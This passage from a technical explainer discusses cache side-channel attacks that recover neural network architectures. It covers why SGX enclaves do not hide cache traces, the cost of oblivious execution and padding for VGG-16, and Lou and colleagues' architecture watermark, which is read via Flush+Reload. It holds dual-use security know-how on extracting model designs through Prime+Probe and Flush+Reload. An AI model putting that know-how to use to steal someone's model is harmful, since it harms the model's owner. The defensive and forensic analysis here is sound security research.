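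More recent defences seem to focus on protecting weights. *MACPruning* (2025) proposes what it calls a lightweight defence against recovering a network's parameters through side channels. *Double Strike* (2026) attacks related defences that rely on approximate calculation. Both papers appear to deal with physical measurements such as power consumption. There seems to be no comparable recent measurement of the overhead a cache defence adds to a neural network, and the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues describes such overhead only in phrases such as "moderate slowdown".

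### Why encrypted memory doesn't hide the trace

Enclaves such as Intel's SGX block access by the operating system and encrypt the memory they use. AMD's SEV protects whole virtual machines in a similar way. Even the server's owner can't read the network's weights from such memory.

Encryption protects the contents of memory, but a cache attacker doesn't need to read them. The processor has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, and the decrypted lines take up cache slots like any others. If the attacker has filled those slots, the victim's lines still push the attacker's data out. Flush+Reload is harder because an enclave doesn't normally share its pages with other programs, but Prime+Probe needs no shared pages.

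*Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites several earlier studies that used side channels to monitor programs inside enclaves. Its own experiments ran on an ordinary workstation, so they don't show how well a cache attack works on a network inside an enclave. Park and colleagues' attack did recover architectures from SGX enclaves, but it did so by timing single instructions.

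Using an enclave can mean defending against a stronger attacker. An enclave is meant to protect the network from the machine's operator, so the operator now counts as a possible attacker. The operator can stop every other program to get a clean trace, which an ordinary cloud customer can't do.

### The price of identical traces

Hiding an architecture completely would require oblivious execution, meaning that the program leaves the same trace whatever network it runs. A dense network's trace already depends little on its weights. To hide the architecture, the program would have to do the same amount of work in the same order for every design the owner wants to make indistinguishable.

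Padding every convolutional layer in VGG-16 to the same matrix dimensions would require about 100 times as many multiplications. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the 13 layers normally need about 15.3 billion. Their largest matrix dimensions are m = 50,176, k = 4,608 and n = 512, but no single layer has all three. If the program padded every layer to these dimensions, each would need about 118 billion multiplications, and all 13 together about 1.5 trillion. The attacker could still count the layers.

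The owner could save most of this by padding each layer to the nearest of a few standard sizes. The attacker would then learn the standard size but not the exact one. Adding enough dummy layers to reach a fixed total would also hide the network's depth, but would require more computation.

Oblivious RAM is a more general technique that hides which addresses a program uses. It replaces each access with several accesses to addresses that look random, and keeps moving the data. On its own it doesn't hide how many accesses the program makes, so a large layer would still take longer than a small one.

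The Maryland survey reports defenses for accelerators, such as shuffling each layer's data in memory before use and adding dummy accesses. These exponentially increase the number of possible architectures an attacker must consider, and they need far fewer memory accesses than oblivious RAM. They were designed for an attacker who watches the addresses passing between a chip and its external memory, so their effect on a cache attack is uncertain.

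### Recognising a stolen design by its trace

The owner of a network can also use cache timing to look for stolen copies. Lou and colleagues embed a watermark in a network's architecture, then check for it in the cache trace of a suspected copy. Most earlier watermarks were in the weights, where a thief could damage them by training the model further.

The method is for networks found by an automated search. Such a search often designs a small group of connected operations, called a cell, and stacks copies of it to build the network.

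1. The owner chooses a chain of up to four connections in the cell and assigns a random operation to each, for example a pooling step followed by three particular convolutions.
2. The search program designs the rest of the cell around them, and the owner trains the resulting network.
3. To check a suspicious model, the owner records its trace and looks for the chosen operations in the right order, ignoring everything else.

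Each operation in the chain needs the result of the one before, so a thief can't change their order.

Lou and colleagues extended Cache Telepathy to read the mark. Searched networks often use separable convolutions, which filter each incoming map separately and then combine the results. OpenBLAS runs these as a quick series of short multiplications, one per map, followed by a single different one. The test network had 33 maps there, and the trace showed 33 short clusters. An attacker can therefore count the maps in this type of layer exactly, without assuming that the number is a multiple of 64.

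The mark lowers accuracy because it restricts the search. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked network was 96.53% accurate and the least accurate marked one 96.16%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.97% to 72.73% with four fixed operations. Lou and colleagues call the effect negligible, but a loss of 1.24 percentage points might matter to a firm that paid for a search to gain one.

They also tried to hide the mark by retraining the network, zeroing up to 90% of its weights, changing the order of independent operations and adding useless ones, but it remained visible each time. Pruning whole operations can remove it, but removing just one of the four lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 55.62% and 93.38%. A lucky thief would therefore lose only about three points, and the paper doesn't report whether further training could restore them.

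These results also suggest that adding extra operations may not reliably hide an architecture, since someone who knows the pattern can still find it among them. The mark's survival doesn't prove that such a defence would fail, however, because a thief has the harder task of finding an unknown design.

An owner also has to avoid accusing an innocent firm whose search happened to choose the same operations. Lou and colleagues calculated that the probability of such a match is below 0.03%, assuming that the search picks every operation equally often. They found no match in 100 ordinary searches, but with so few searches the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Those searches also strongly preferred certain operations, contrary to the assumption. An owner can make an accidental match less likely by choosing operations that the search rarely uses.

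The owner needs the same access to the suspicious model as a cache attacker would. Lou and colleagues consider a thief who sells the stolen model inside an enclave, so the owner can run it on its own machine. If the thief keeps the model on private servers instead, the owner cannot monitor the cache. A thief could also ship the model with a private copy of OpenBLAS, which would block the Flush+Reload recording used in the experiments. The owner would then have to try Prime+Probe.
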